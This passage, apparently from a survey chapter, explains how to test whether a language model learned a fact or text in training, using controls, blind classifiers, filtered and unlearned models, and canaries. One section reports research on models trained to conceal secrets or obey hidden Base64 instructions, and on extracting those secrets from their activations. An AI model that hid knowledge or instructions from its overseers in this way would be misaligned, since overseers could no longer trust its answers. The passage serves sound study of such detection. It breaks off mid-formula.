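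The experiment also shows how badly the chance rate can mislead. On books published after their training data ended, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original passage 31% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%. The better models had become good at telling human prose from paraphrases. A naive choice rate of 78% still leaves some room for recognition to show, but Rosenblat and colleagues warn that the difference recognition makes could disappear in single paragraphs once the rate passes 96%. With models stronger than GPT-4o, paraphrase foils may already leave very little room.

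Rosenblat and colleagues tested for a date effect in several ways. Each passage is compared only with paraphrases that contain the same names and ideas, so changes of subject over the years should largely cancel out, though changes of style might not. They also tested GPT-4o Mini, which has the same training cutoff as GPT-4o, on the same books. If the older passages were easier to spot for some reason unrelated to training on them, GPT-4o Mini should have done better on them too, unless it was too weak to detect the difference.

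The researchers also moved the dividing date. For single paragraphs, dates before the real cutoff gave an AUC between 0.53 and 0.58, and the real cutoff gave 0.635. But some later dates gave higher values, which should not happen if every book after the cutoff was unseen.

Two of the five "unseen" books had leaked, because O'Reilly sells draft chapters before publication. *Building Green Software*, dated March 2024, had been partly available since July 2023, and nine of the sixteen chapters of *Deciphering Data Architectures* were online by September 2023, just before the cutoff. Dropping *Building Green Software* raised GPT-4o's AUC on all paragraphs, free and paywalled, from 0.79 to 0.86. The leak had made the control too strict, and it showed that a publication date after the cutoff does not guarantee that the model could not have read the text.

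New paraphrases changed the result here too, but in the opposite direction from Duarte and colleagues' experiment. On a sample of 1,280 paragraphs, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.74 with the original paraphrases by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.85 with paraphrases by a Gemma model, and 0.81 with paraphrases by a Qwen model. A tester should repeat such a test with at least two paraphrasers before trusting a difference of 0.1.

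DE-COP also works much better on whole books than on short texts. Its AUC for GPT-4o fell to 0.64 on single paywalled paragraphs. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to 600 separate passages with GPT-3.5 and scored about 58 to 63 out of 100. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on DE-COP but calls the data behind its evaluation questionable.

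### A classifier that never sees the model

A simple way to test such data is to label the texts "old" and "new", train a classifier on most of them and check whether it can sort the rest. The classifier gets no information from the language model, so any success must come from differences between the texts themselves. If the classifier does as well as the method under test, that method may be measuring the same differences.

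Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, ran this check on eight datasets that researchers had used to demonstrate methods for detecting training data. Their main classifier used only the words a text contained. Others used dates, or rare phrases that occurred mostly in the old texts. On all eight datasets, a blind classifier, which did not use the model, beat the best published result of any method that did.

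One of the methods it undid was Min-K% Prob. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that a text the model has not read will contain a few words that surprise it. They took the 20% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averaged the logarithms:

score(x) = (1/E) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), over the E least probable tokens

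A high score suggests that the model has read the text. WikiMIA, a dataset built to evaluate the method, contains 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and 394 about events from 2023 onwards. The method's average AUC on this dataset was 0.72.

But anyone can sort most of these articles by looking for the year. Das and colleagues extracted the dates from each text and checked whether the latest was before 2023. This identified 52.3% of the old articles while misclassifying at most 5% of the new ones, compared with 43.2% for the best published method. The table compares the best published results with blind classifiers on four of the datasets.

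| Texts compared | Measure | Best method using the model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events, before 2017 and from 2023 (WikiMIA) | Old texts caught, with 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Memorised books and books from 2023 (BookMIA) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books, added before and after February 2019 | Old texts caught, with 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
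| Scientific papers from February and March 2023 | Old texts caught, with 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The Gutenberg result is the most instructive, because the researchers who built that dataset had tried to remove the date effect. All the books in both groups first appeared between 1850 and 1910, and the groups differed only in when Project Gutenberg added them. But the site had changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html", and the classifier picked up traces like this. Even using only the text of the books, it identified 16.6% of those added earlier, with a false positive rate of 1%. Scientific papers showed traces of a gap of just one month. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file name from a conference with a March deadline.

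Shi and colleagues had used books like those in BookMIA to set a threshold for GPT-3, which they then applied to 100 other copyrighted books. They concluded that for nearly 90 of them, more than half of the excerpts had been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 may well have been trained on these books, but the blind classifier shows that a threshold which separates famous old books from new ones could be separating them by age or style.

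DE-COP took 90 of its 165 titles from the BookMIA list. Das and colleagues expected its data to have the same flaw, so they left it out of their study. A blind classifier would very probably succeed on these books. That would be weaker evidence against DE-COP than against Min-K% Prob, because a word that reveals a book's age can appear in the paraphrases as well as in the original. For a recognition test, the tester should train the classifier to pick the original from each list of options, then compare its accuracy on old and new books. If it is more accurate on the old books, *n* and *u* probably differ.

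Passing one blind test does not prove that two sets are alike. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied a similar check to recent collections of texts and images and found severe differences in most of them. It judged LAION-MI, a collection of captioned images, mostly unaffected, but Das and colleagues had found differences there by checking single characters in the captions. The unseen captions had gone through a translation program that never produced certain characters found in the other captions.

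### What remained after cleaning

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to obtain old and new texts that differ only by chance. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, and some publish both the order and copies of the model saved during training. A copy saved partway through the first pass over the data has been trained on everything before that point and nothing after it, and the shuffling decided which texts fell on which side.

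The researchers used a copy of Pythia, a family of open models, from step 97,000 of training. It had been trained on the texts from earlier steps but not on those from the next 1,500. Four blind classifiers, each trained on 4,000 texts from either side of that step, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505.

Six published detection methods then had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 across five sizes of Pythia, none significantly above 0.5. Min-K% Prob, which had scored 0.67 on WikiMIA with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, now scored 0.489. On OLMo 7B, another open model, the best of five methods reached 0.521, only 1.6 standard errors above 0.5.

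Models may still retain some of their training text despite these results. The models tested were trained on most of these texts only once, and the largest had 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which a stronger method succeeded by training many reference models for comparison. They did not test DE-COP, which pools hundreds of answers about a book that may appear many times in the training data. But the earlier evidence for these six methods had come largely from texts that anyone could tell apart without a model, and nearly all of the apparent detection disappeared once that difference was gone.

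### Making the two sets alike

Random assignment is the surest way to make *n* and *u* equal, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) cites the confusion between date and training as a reason to use it. A developer who wants to run recognition tests later could collect documents about a thousand old congresses, withhold a random half from training and write the same kind of question about all of them. The developer should remove duplicates before dividing the documents. Wang and colleagues explain that a developer who removes them afterwards may compare the withheld half only with the training data. Two copies of a rare document would then both survive in the withheld half, whereas one would be deleted from the training half. An earlier study found that blind classifiers reached AUCs of up to 0.86 on datasets cleaned this way.

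An outside tester has to match the questions instead. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches seen and unseen texts on quality, date range and vocabulary. It also includes a deliberately mismatched version, so a tester can see how much of a method's success comes from the mismatch.

For the bell founders, the tester could look for other congresses from around 1911 whose records exist only in undigitised archives. Unlike invented or recent congresses, these have real answers from the same period. But congresses that left so little trace may have been small and more likely to meet in minor towns. The tester can correct for this by choosing test and control questions so that capitals make up the same share of correct answers in both sets.

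One person should write the foils for both sets by the same method, preferably without knowing which facts the model could have learned. Otherwise the writer may unconsciously make one set easier. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a set of four-option questions about invented events, reports from inspection that most readers could usually rule out one or two foils without the source document. A respondent who rules out one foil and guesses among the rest is right a third of the time, and one who rules out two is right half the time. This does no harm if it happens equally often in the real questions, but it would if the tester took the foils for those questions from somewhere else.

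Recent congresses remain useful where no archive is available, but the tester has to check when the answer first became public. Organisers often announce the site of a congress years ahead, so a model trained before the congress can still have learned its location.

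## Models that never met the fact

A tester can also put the same question and foils to another model whose training text never mentioned the bell founders' congress. The tester then does not have to argue that two questions are equally tempting. The difficulty is instead in getting a suitable second model, which ideally would differ from the tested one only in lacking this fact.

### Twins that differ by lot

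Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, built pairs of models that come close to the ideal. One model in each pair learned from a large collection of English web pages. The other learned from the same pages in nearly the same order, with book passages, biographies and exam questions inserted among them. The researchers first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the first model would not be trained on those texts. They then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training text, and the paired models did equally well on general tests.

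The invented biographies show why such a pair is useful. Wei and colleagues drew each person's nationality at random but chose a name to suit it. Any model can therefore guess the nationality from the name, much as Astrid Lindgren's name suggests Sweden, but not the birthday. Asking the untouched twin both questions gives a tester the naive choice rate for each, without having to work out how much the name helps.

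The texts that drew a zero supply a second control. The inserted exam questions may have given the second twin some practice at exams in general, which would raise its score on facts it never saw. If A is the score on inserted facts, B the score on facts left out, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the twin with insertions and the twin without, then

effect of exposure = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

The second bracket removes the practice effect.

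This works only for facts that the developer planted before training. It is also expensive, since each pair takes two full training runs. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the texts that stood out most in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with small models were unconventional ones, such as tables, bullet lists and passages in capitals. A plainly worded fact with a predictable answer will usually show a smaller gap between the twins, so measuring it requires a good control.

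### What a tester can get instead

Most testers have to settle for one of the following.

| Control | Cost | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| The same model retrained without the documents | A full training run for each set of facts | Chance differences between runs; other documents that imply the fact |
| A model trained on filtered text | A full training run, which then serves for a whole subject | General knowledge that the filter removed along with the facts |
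| A checkpoint from before the model met the fact | Almost nothing, if the developer saved one | Everything else the model learned afterwards |
| A model with an earlier cutoff | Almost nothing | Differences in skill, size and training text |
| A smaller model | Almost nothing | The ability to guess well; it may also know the fact |
| An unlearned model | A short extra round of training | Whether the fact is gone or only hard to reach |

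An earlier training cutoff helps only with recent facts. It can't help with a congress held in 1911, because every ordinary model learned from text written long afterwards. It did help O'Brien and colleagues screen their biology questions. One of the models they used, Llama 3.3, has a reported cutoff of December 2023. The questions became public in March 2024, so the model could hardly have memorised them, but its training text could have covered the biology behind them.

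Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment showed that a smaller model may miss clues that a larger model would use to guess. A smaller model is still the most tempting choice of control because it needs little compute.

### A model without dangerous biology

Filtering the training data is the most thorough substitute researchers have tried on a model of useful size. O'Brien and colleagues wanted open models that could not help anyone make a biological weapon, so they removed the relevant texts before training. They used Llama 3.3 to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, then pruned the list to 6,178 terms. The "strong" filter discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training text and 9% of a final portion richer in science. The "weak" filter treated the main text the same way, but in the final portion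 a small classifier reviewed each flagged document, and about half were kept.

They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, so a developer who is already training a model could filter its data cheaply, but training a second model would still be expensive.

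The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the four-option biology questions, including the robust ones, which at least one of three other models could not answer from the options alone. In the last column, the models scored each option separately, without seeing the list of options.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 discarded questions | 868 robust questions | Options scored separately (1,076 questions) |
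|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

On the robust questions, the unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance but only about 9 points above otherwise identical models trained on filtered data. The filtered models, which were trained without most of the relevant texts, therefore show about half as much apparent knowledge of dangerous biology. Their remaining margin above chance could come from clues left in the options, ordinary biology, or documents that the filter missed. When the models could not compare the options, the strongly filtered one fell to chance. This suggests that much of the help came from seeing the options together, although the two sets of questions are not identical.

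The naive choice rates from the two filters differ by almost 8 points on the discarded questions. Neither filter is the right one, because a strict filter removes knowledge that an ignorant but educated respondent should have, and a lenient one may let the facts through. The term list was certainly strict. It included "coronaviruses", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", and in a trial on labelled papers and web pages, fewer than half of the documents it flagged belonged to the target subject. On MMLU, the strongly filtered model lost less than 2 points and the weakly filtered one almost nothing, but MMLU is too broad an exam to measure guessing in virology well.

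A low score can also come from lack of practice with multiple-choice questions, because a filter might remove exam papers along with the biology. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by giving the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model further training on nearly 100,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, with the biology removed. Both improved by 2 points on the robust questions, so the gap between them stayed the same. The filtered models also did well on another set of biology questions when the prompt contained the summary of a paper that gave the answer. This suggests that they lacked the facts rather than the ability to use them, as a control should.

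A failed experiment from the same work gives more reason to doubt such controls. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific papers with false details and mixed the results into the training of filtered models. They expected the scores on dangerous biology to fall further, but on most of their tests the scores were more likely to rise. Since false papers should not teach true facts, the researchers suspect that the models became more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the options. If so, a model trained on more text from the field can guess better than another that is equally ignorant of the facts. The ordinary filtered models would then understate the naive choice rate of an unfiltered one.

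The comparison is also unreliable when the control is not a twin of the model being tested. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size from another developer, scored 64.6% on the robust questions. That is 30 points above the strongly filtered model, but also 21 points above the unfiltered twin, which was also trained on the dangerous biology. Llama had far more training, which probably gave it more knowledge of the subject but also likely made it better at guessing. Comparing it with the filtered model can't show how much of its lead comes from each.

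### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that deletes whole documents would remove a long history of Viennese hotels because one paragraph mentions the bell founders. The control would then be trained on less text about Vienna in general, and how likely it is to guess Vienna depends on that text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the medical tokens, to keep medicine out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while leaving biology in. A small classifier used context to identify these tokens, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term.

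One way of handling the marked tokens, called loss masking, lets the model read a medical word as part of the text but doesn't train it to predict the word. The other replaces the word with a blank placeholder. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction in computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores dropped slightly in biology and hardly changed in other sciences.

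Placeholders are safer for a test that reads activations, because a model that has read a word thousands of times without learning to predict it may still have formed some representation of it, as Rathi and Radford point out. However, placeholders leave many gaps in the training text.

Even a well-filtered model can respond differently to material it has never learned. A probe on the filtered models could separate medical tokens from others almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model, and for larger models the difference nearly disappeared. The researchers suspect that the models distinguish tokens they have trained on from tokens they have not. In that case, if a filter removed the name of one virus from the training text and a question offered that virus as the true option among three familiar ones, the virus would stand out in the activations of a model that was never trained on it.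 A tester who filters out the true option therefore has to filter the foils to the same extent.

### Unlearned models

Unlearning trains a finished model further until it stops giving certain answers. It takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a new training run and, judged by scores alone, often works better than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, a method that trains small additions to the network so that activations on dangerous text turn away from their original direction. The models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice questions than the filtered ones.

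They then trained all the models a little further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, but the scores of the models with circuit breaking rose rapidly. The articles could not have taught those models the answers, so they must already have had the knowledge.

Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. They had trained their unlearned model to produce activations in a random direction when it read medical text. At first it predicted medical text much worse than any filtered model did. But at 1.8 billion parameters, it caught up using a thirteenth as much text as the placeholder model and a third as much as the loss-masked model.

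An unlearned model can thus make the naive choice rate look too low or too high. The rate may be too low because scrambled activations make the model choose worse than one that is only guessing. It may be too high because the model's activations still contain the fact, which a probe may detect. Before using any model as a control, a tester with access to its weights can repeat the Wikipedia check. If training on unrelated text brings the answer back, the model still held the fact and was not a naive control.

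### A model before it learned its secret

When a model learns a fact in a short round of extra training, the tester can use the model from before that training as the control. No other control is as similar to the trained model for so little effort. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes three kinds of model that were trained to keep a secret and have a known starting model. They are the models that know the user's gender, models that give hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never say it, and a model that obeys instructions written in Base64, a simple code, without revealing them.

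The gender models took a test much like a recognition test. Each of its 400 questions, such as how much iron the user needs, had one answer that was right for women and another that was right for men. The untouched model scored about at chance, as expected. The researchers also tested the untouched model with the user's gender stated at the start of each question, and used that score as a ceiling for the secret-keeping models. This control serves the same purpose as the pilot with insiders in the forced-choice test.

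In the main experiment, a smaller model tried to guess the secret from a conversation, sometimes with the help of information that the researchers had extracted from the secret-keeper's activations. As a control, they extracted the same kind of information from the untouched model. With the conversation alone, the guesser named the secret word 42% of the time. Adding words read from the secret-keeper's middle layers raised this to 84%, while adding words read from the untouched model lowered it to 19%, because irrelevant words misled the guesser. For the gender models, the guesser was right 85% of the time with descriptions of the secret-keeper's active features and 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, with descriptions of the untouched model's.

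With the secret-keeper's activations, the score was 65 points higher than with the control's (19%), but only 42 points higher than with no extra information. The 42-point gap is the better measure of what the secret-keeper's activations contributed, because the control's activations lowered the score.

For the coded instructions, the best method scored 49 out of 100 with the secret-keeper and 27 with the untouched model, compared with 24 for the conversation alone. The untouched model's slight gain probably reflects its existing ability to decode some Base64.

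An untouched model also differs from a secret-keeper in more than the secret. It has not practised giving hints or refusing to answer. A model taught a different secret would control for this, and it costs only a short training run on a single chip. The researchers had such models, since they trained three on different words and others on each gender, but they averaged over them and used only the untouched model as the control. A tester could compare the "gold" and "moon" models directly by giving both models both words:

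D = [log P(gold) − log P(moon)] in the "gold" model − [log P(gold) − log P(moon)] in the "moon" model

If all models give "gold" a higher probability than the other word, that difference appears in both brackets and cancels. Any effect of secret-keeping that is the same for both words also cancels. D need not be positive, because the training strongly suppressed the English form of the secret word and the "gold" model might therefore give "gold" an unusually low probability. Avoiding the true option can then be the evidence, as it was with Randy's fourteen wrong answers.

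A large D on such models doesn't guarantee that the test will work on facts learned in ordinary training. In an earlier draft, the researchers taught the word and gender secrets without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secret left such a strong mark on the activations that it was unrealistically easy to extract. No control would have revealed the problem, because the untouched model did lack the mark.

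### Reference models

Researchers who try to detect training data have long used models without the target text, which they call reference models. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, explain the leading method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack. If *p* is the probability that a model gives to the right answer for an example *x*, its score is

s = log(p / (1 − p))

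The tester trains several reference models on data without *x* and finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. The result for the tested model is

Λ = 1 − Φ((s − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Λ is the probability that a model without *x* would score at least as high, so a small value suggests that the tested model trained on *x*. The mean μ plays the part of the naive choice rate, and σ adds something that a single control can't supply, namely how much naive models differ from one another.

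The calculation is reliable only if the reference models lack the fact but otherwise have similar knowledge to the tested model. Suppose that a model which has never read about the bell founders gives Vienna a probability of 0.85, so *s* is 1.73. Reference models trained on similar text have a mean score of 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Then Λ is 0.28, which gives no reason to think that the model has read the proceedings. If the tester has only reference models trained mostly on computer code, they know little about congresses and give Vienna a probability of 0.50. Their mean score is 0, and with the same standard deviation Λ drops to 0.002, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had read the proceedings. Outside testers rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, and Rita and colleagues cite earlier work by Mattern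 and others that criticises reference-model methods for assuming such knowledge.

### Asking about the neighbours

That earlier work replaced the reference models with neighbouring texts, which are slightly altered versions of the target that the tested model was presumably not trained on. Rita and colleagues develop the same idea for images. They keep the formula but calculate μ and σ from the tested model's scores on images that resemble the target, so no other model has to be trained.

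The glove makers' congress was a neighbour in this sense. A neighbour can be too far from the target, like the gondola builders' congress, or too close to it. A model that has memorised the fact about the bell founders' congress will also use that memory to answer a question about a "congress of bell casters", so the tester will subtract the memory the test is meant to detect. The experiments with images showed this directly. When an image generator changed the target only a little, the scores looked like those of models that had trained on it, while larger changes brought the scores close to those of models that had not. Nobody has a formula for the right distance, which varies with the example and the model.

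A developer can reduce the problem by scoring the neighbours on an early checkpoint, saved before the model had memorised individual examples. On one set of small images, this method caught 85% of the training images while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the others. Reference models caught 97%, and a threshold not calibrated to each image caught 23%. For models trained to memorise less, neighbours caught 21% and reference models caught 69%.

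These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers reported the best of several generator settings and chose the checkpoint that revealed the most. A tester who doesn't know the answers can't make those choices. They also gave every target image a wrong label, so a model could learn the label only by memorising it. A memorised wrong label is much easier to detect than knowledge of an answer like Vienna, which an ignorant model already favours. They tested only image classifiers and left language models to later work.

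### How the fact gets in anyway

A control can also fail because it has the fact after all. In a trial on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of those on the target subject. This is an excellent filter, but it lets one document in fifty through. If *m* documents state a fact and each escapes independently, the probability that at least one reaches the model is

1 − 0.98ᵐ

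If a filter independently misses 2% of the documents that state a fact, the chance that at least one gets through is 2% for a fact in a single document, 18% for a fact in ten and 64% for a fact in fifty. Common facts are therefore the hardest to keep out of the training data. In practice, documents that express the fact in everyday words are likely to escape together. Even a brief mention can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English pages that happened to quote a few French sentences.

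A single stray document does not always spoil a control. Wei and colleagues found that a text appearing once leaves a weaker trace when the training collection is large than when it is small, and that models can forget text that appears only early in training. But before trusting a control, the tester should check for leaks by searching its training text for the delegates' names and the date as well as for "bell founders". This is possible only if the developer has published the text.

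A capable control model may be able to infer the fact without having read a document that states it. Suppose its training text includes a founder's letters from the summer of 1911, which mention colleagues from nine countries and complain about the noise of the Ringstrasse. A strong model could work out Vienna from these letters, just as a model in *Connecting the Dots* identified Paris. This is a good control for testing whether the tested model read the proceedings, because the tested model could have made the same deduction. But it is misleading for testing whether the tested model can supply the fact, because both models can and the comparison therefore shows no difference.

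### Whose guesses can stand in for whose?

When no twin exists, the tester has to assume that ignorant models guess alike. *The One-Word Census* at first appears to support this. It compared 87 models from the larger laboratories and companies with 18 small, search-based or specially tuned ones, and the two groups had the same most common answer in 82 of 96 categories. For example, models of every kind answer "oak" when asked for a tree.

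But models that share a favourite answer can still give it at different rates. In the median category, the favourite took 58% of all answers. Two answers drawn at random from that pool would match between 34% and 51% of the time, depending on how the other answers are spread. The match rate is at least 90% for trees but about 23% for gemstones, where diamond, sapphire, ruby and emerald divide most of the answers. One model is therefore a good substitute for another mainly where every model has the same strong preference, and recognition is hardest to detect on those questions. The quirks of individual models matter more once a tester has found well-matched foils.

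Some models have very stable quirks. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while the general favourite was cheddar. If gouda had been the true option in a recognition test with other models as controls, Fable's consistent choice of it would have looked like knowledge.

Choosing a relative as the control helps less than one might expect. Of the 93 models with relatives in the census, 56 had unusual answers most similar to those of a relative, compared with about 43 expected from more general habits. Two DeepSeek releases built on the same base model had different favourites in 40 of the 96 categories. One of them varied its answers so much that eight runs can't identify its favourite precisely, but that variation would also make it a poor control.

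The stage of training matters too. One open model gave the general favourite 23% of the time before its first round of training as an assistant and 54% afterwards. Part of that increase came from learning to answer in one word, but using a base model as the control may well underestimate the finished assistant's tendency to guess Vienna. The tested model and the control should also run in the same mode, because 22 of 25 models that could answer with or without reasoning first gave more conventional answers when they reasoned.

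These were open-ended questions, and choosing from a list of four towns may make models' answers more alike or less alike. The tester can find out by giving the tested model and the proposed control questions whose answers neither can have learned. If the tested model picks the capital for the glove makers and other invented congresses 80% of the time and the control does so 78% of the time, the control's answer about the bell founders is useful. If the control picks it only 45% of the time, the tester should look for another model.

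## Calculating whether ignorance explains the choice

Once a tester has a control, they can compare how often the tested model picks Vienna in the bell founders' question with how often an ignorant model does. A difference between the two rates can still come from luck or a badly measured control. Calculating whether ignorance explains the choice is simplest when the tester draws the true option at random, which fixes the naive choice rate in advance.

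### One number in a billion

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted a canary, the sentence "The random number is 281265017", in a small collection of financial news and trained a language model on the collection. They had drawn the nine digits at random, so any of a billion numbers could have been the true option, and the rest served as foils. They had the model score the sentence with each of the billion numbers, and the planted number received the highest probability. The second most probable number differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

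The rank of a canary is the number of strings in the set, itself included, that the model finds at least as probable. Suppose that the set has N strings and that the model was not trained on the canary. Whatever the model's preferences, at most *k* strings can have a rank of *k* or better. The draw was uniform and did not affect the model, so the canary is one of those strings with a probability of at most k/N:

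P(rank ≤ k | ignorance) ≤ k/N

The p-value of a canary with rank *r* is therefore r/N, which is one in a billion here. The draw gives each string the same chance of being the true option, so the test is valid even if the model assigns the strings different probabilities and foil equivalence fails for every one of them. An ignorant model may well rank 123456789 first, for example, but the draw will almost never produce that number.

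Carlini and colleagues report the result as exposure:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r = −log₂(r/N)

Exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the p-value, so p = 2^(−exposure). If a developer adds an invented delegate with a random four-digit badge number to the congress proceedings, and the model ranks that badge number 12th of the 10,000 possible numbers, the p-value is 0.0012 and the exposure is 9.7.

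*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) shows that an ignorant model's median exposure over many canaries is 1, not zero. The mean is about 1.44, and a quarter of the canaries reach 2. A single canary needs an exposure of 4.3 before its p-value drops to 0.05.

Exposure is also a poor guide to whether the model will ever produce the string. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that exposure depends on the set of candidates and that even a code ranked first may not appear in the model's output. An exposure of 10 means first place among 1,024 codes but only about 977,000th among a billion. The evidence against ignorance is the same in both cases, because an ignorant model would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of ranking the code that high. When Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing emails, a canary inserted 10,000 times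 reached an exposure of only about 10, and their extraction methods fell far short of recovering it.

If the set is too large to score completely, the tester can draw *m* foils from it at random and count the number *b* that score at least as well as the canary:

p = (1 + b) / (m + 1)

With 999 foils, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001. Carlini and colleagues estimated smaller values by fitting a smooth curve to the scores, but these estimates depend on the curve's shape where there are no samples.

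Exposures from several canaries add up, but the tester can't convert the total to a p-value in the same way as a single exposure. For *m* independently drawn canaries from large sets, the probability that an ignorant model's exposures total at least E is about

P(total ≥ E) = 2^(−E) × Σ (E ln 2)ʲ / j!, for j from 0 to m − 1

Ten canaries with an exposure of 3 each have a total exposure of 30. The probability of ten canaries reaching a total that high by chance is 0.003, whereas a single canary would have one chance in a billion of reaching 30.

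### Comparison texts chosen afterwards

Most testers arrive after training, when it is too late to plant anything. They usually look for texts that the model can't have read and count how often their test wrongly flags one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this count is not a valid false positive rate. They imagine a developer who has collected a text *x* and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false positive rate is how often the test flags *x* in models trained without it:

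needed: P(test flags x), over models trained without x

measured: P(test flags x′), over other unseen texts x′, in one model

The first probability is over different models for one text, and the second is over different texts for one model. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without *x* happen to assign it a high probability, but none assigns a high probability to any of the comparison texts. The true rate is therefore 50%, but the measured rate is zero. A similar problem arises with the Vienna question if the comparison congresses all met in small towns, because an ignorant model would fail on those and still pick Vienna.

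The rank test would avoid this problem if *x* were drawn at random from the comparison texts, but it seldom is. Texts published after the training data ends differ from earlier ones in date and style, as the blind classifiers showed. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected that kind of text a year before the cutoff, in which case the model has read none of them.

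A writer could also compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, but the final version is probably better written, and publishing it affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still rank the text with "Harry Potter" higher. The rank test would show that the choice of name had affected the model, but not that the model had trained on the books. A canary for detecting training on a particular document should therefore be something that nobody will repeat, such as a random code hidden in a web page.

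Rezaei and Liu (2022) had raised a related objection in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They found that tests with a low false positive rate on a whole dataset often flagged unseen examples that closely resembled training examples. The false positive rate on these examples was up to several thousand times higher. They compared the problem to DNA evidence, where analysts calculate the chance of a coincidental match within the relevant population.

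Several researchers have since tried to make comparison texts usable. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) produce a list on which the expected share of wrong entries stays below a chosen limit α, rather than judging single texts. They give each suspect text a p-value from the formula (1 + b)/(m + 1), using texts known to be unseen as the foils. They then multiply these values by the estimated share of suspect texts that the model has not read, sort them, and list the first *k* texts, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*-th smallest of the M values is at most kα/M. On the WikiMIA articles, with a limit of 5%, an average of 4.9% of the entries were wrong, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method.

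The guarantee holds only if the known unseen texts resemble the unseen texts among the suspects. They did in this experiment, because the researchers drew both at random from the same recent articles. A tester with old suspect texts and new comparison texts cannot assume this resemblance, so the experiment does not answer the main objection.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) report a failure of dataset inference in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*. The method pools weak signals from many texts and compares a suspect collection with one held back from training. The researchers shuffled a single blogger's posts and trained a model on some of them. The method then wrongly flagged posts that were not used in training as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or less, because different posts have different topics.

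They therefore train a text generator on the suspect texts and have it write alternative endings. One classifier tries to tell the real endings from the generated ones by the text alone, and another also gets the tested model's scores. The result counts as evidence of training only if the second classifier does better than the first. This is a sensible way to subtract what the wording gives away, but it takes a lot of text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried it with 2,000 texts per collection, about the size of a benchmark. It was right in 12 of 32 cases, while answering "not trained on" every time would have been right in 16. Ordinary dataset inference, which used properly matched held-out texts, was right in 28.

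Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat the comparison like a medical study in which patients were not assigned to treatments at random. A classifier estimates the probability π that a text with given features belongs to the group used in training. Each unseen text then counts with a weight of

π / (1 − π)

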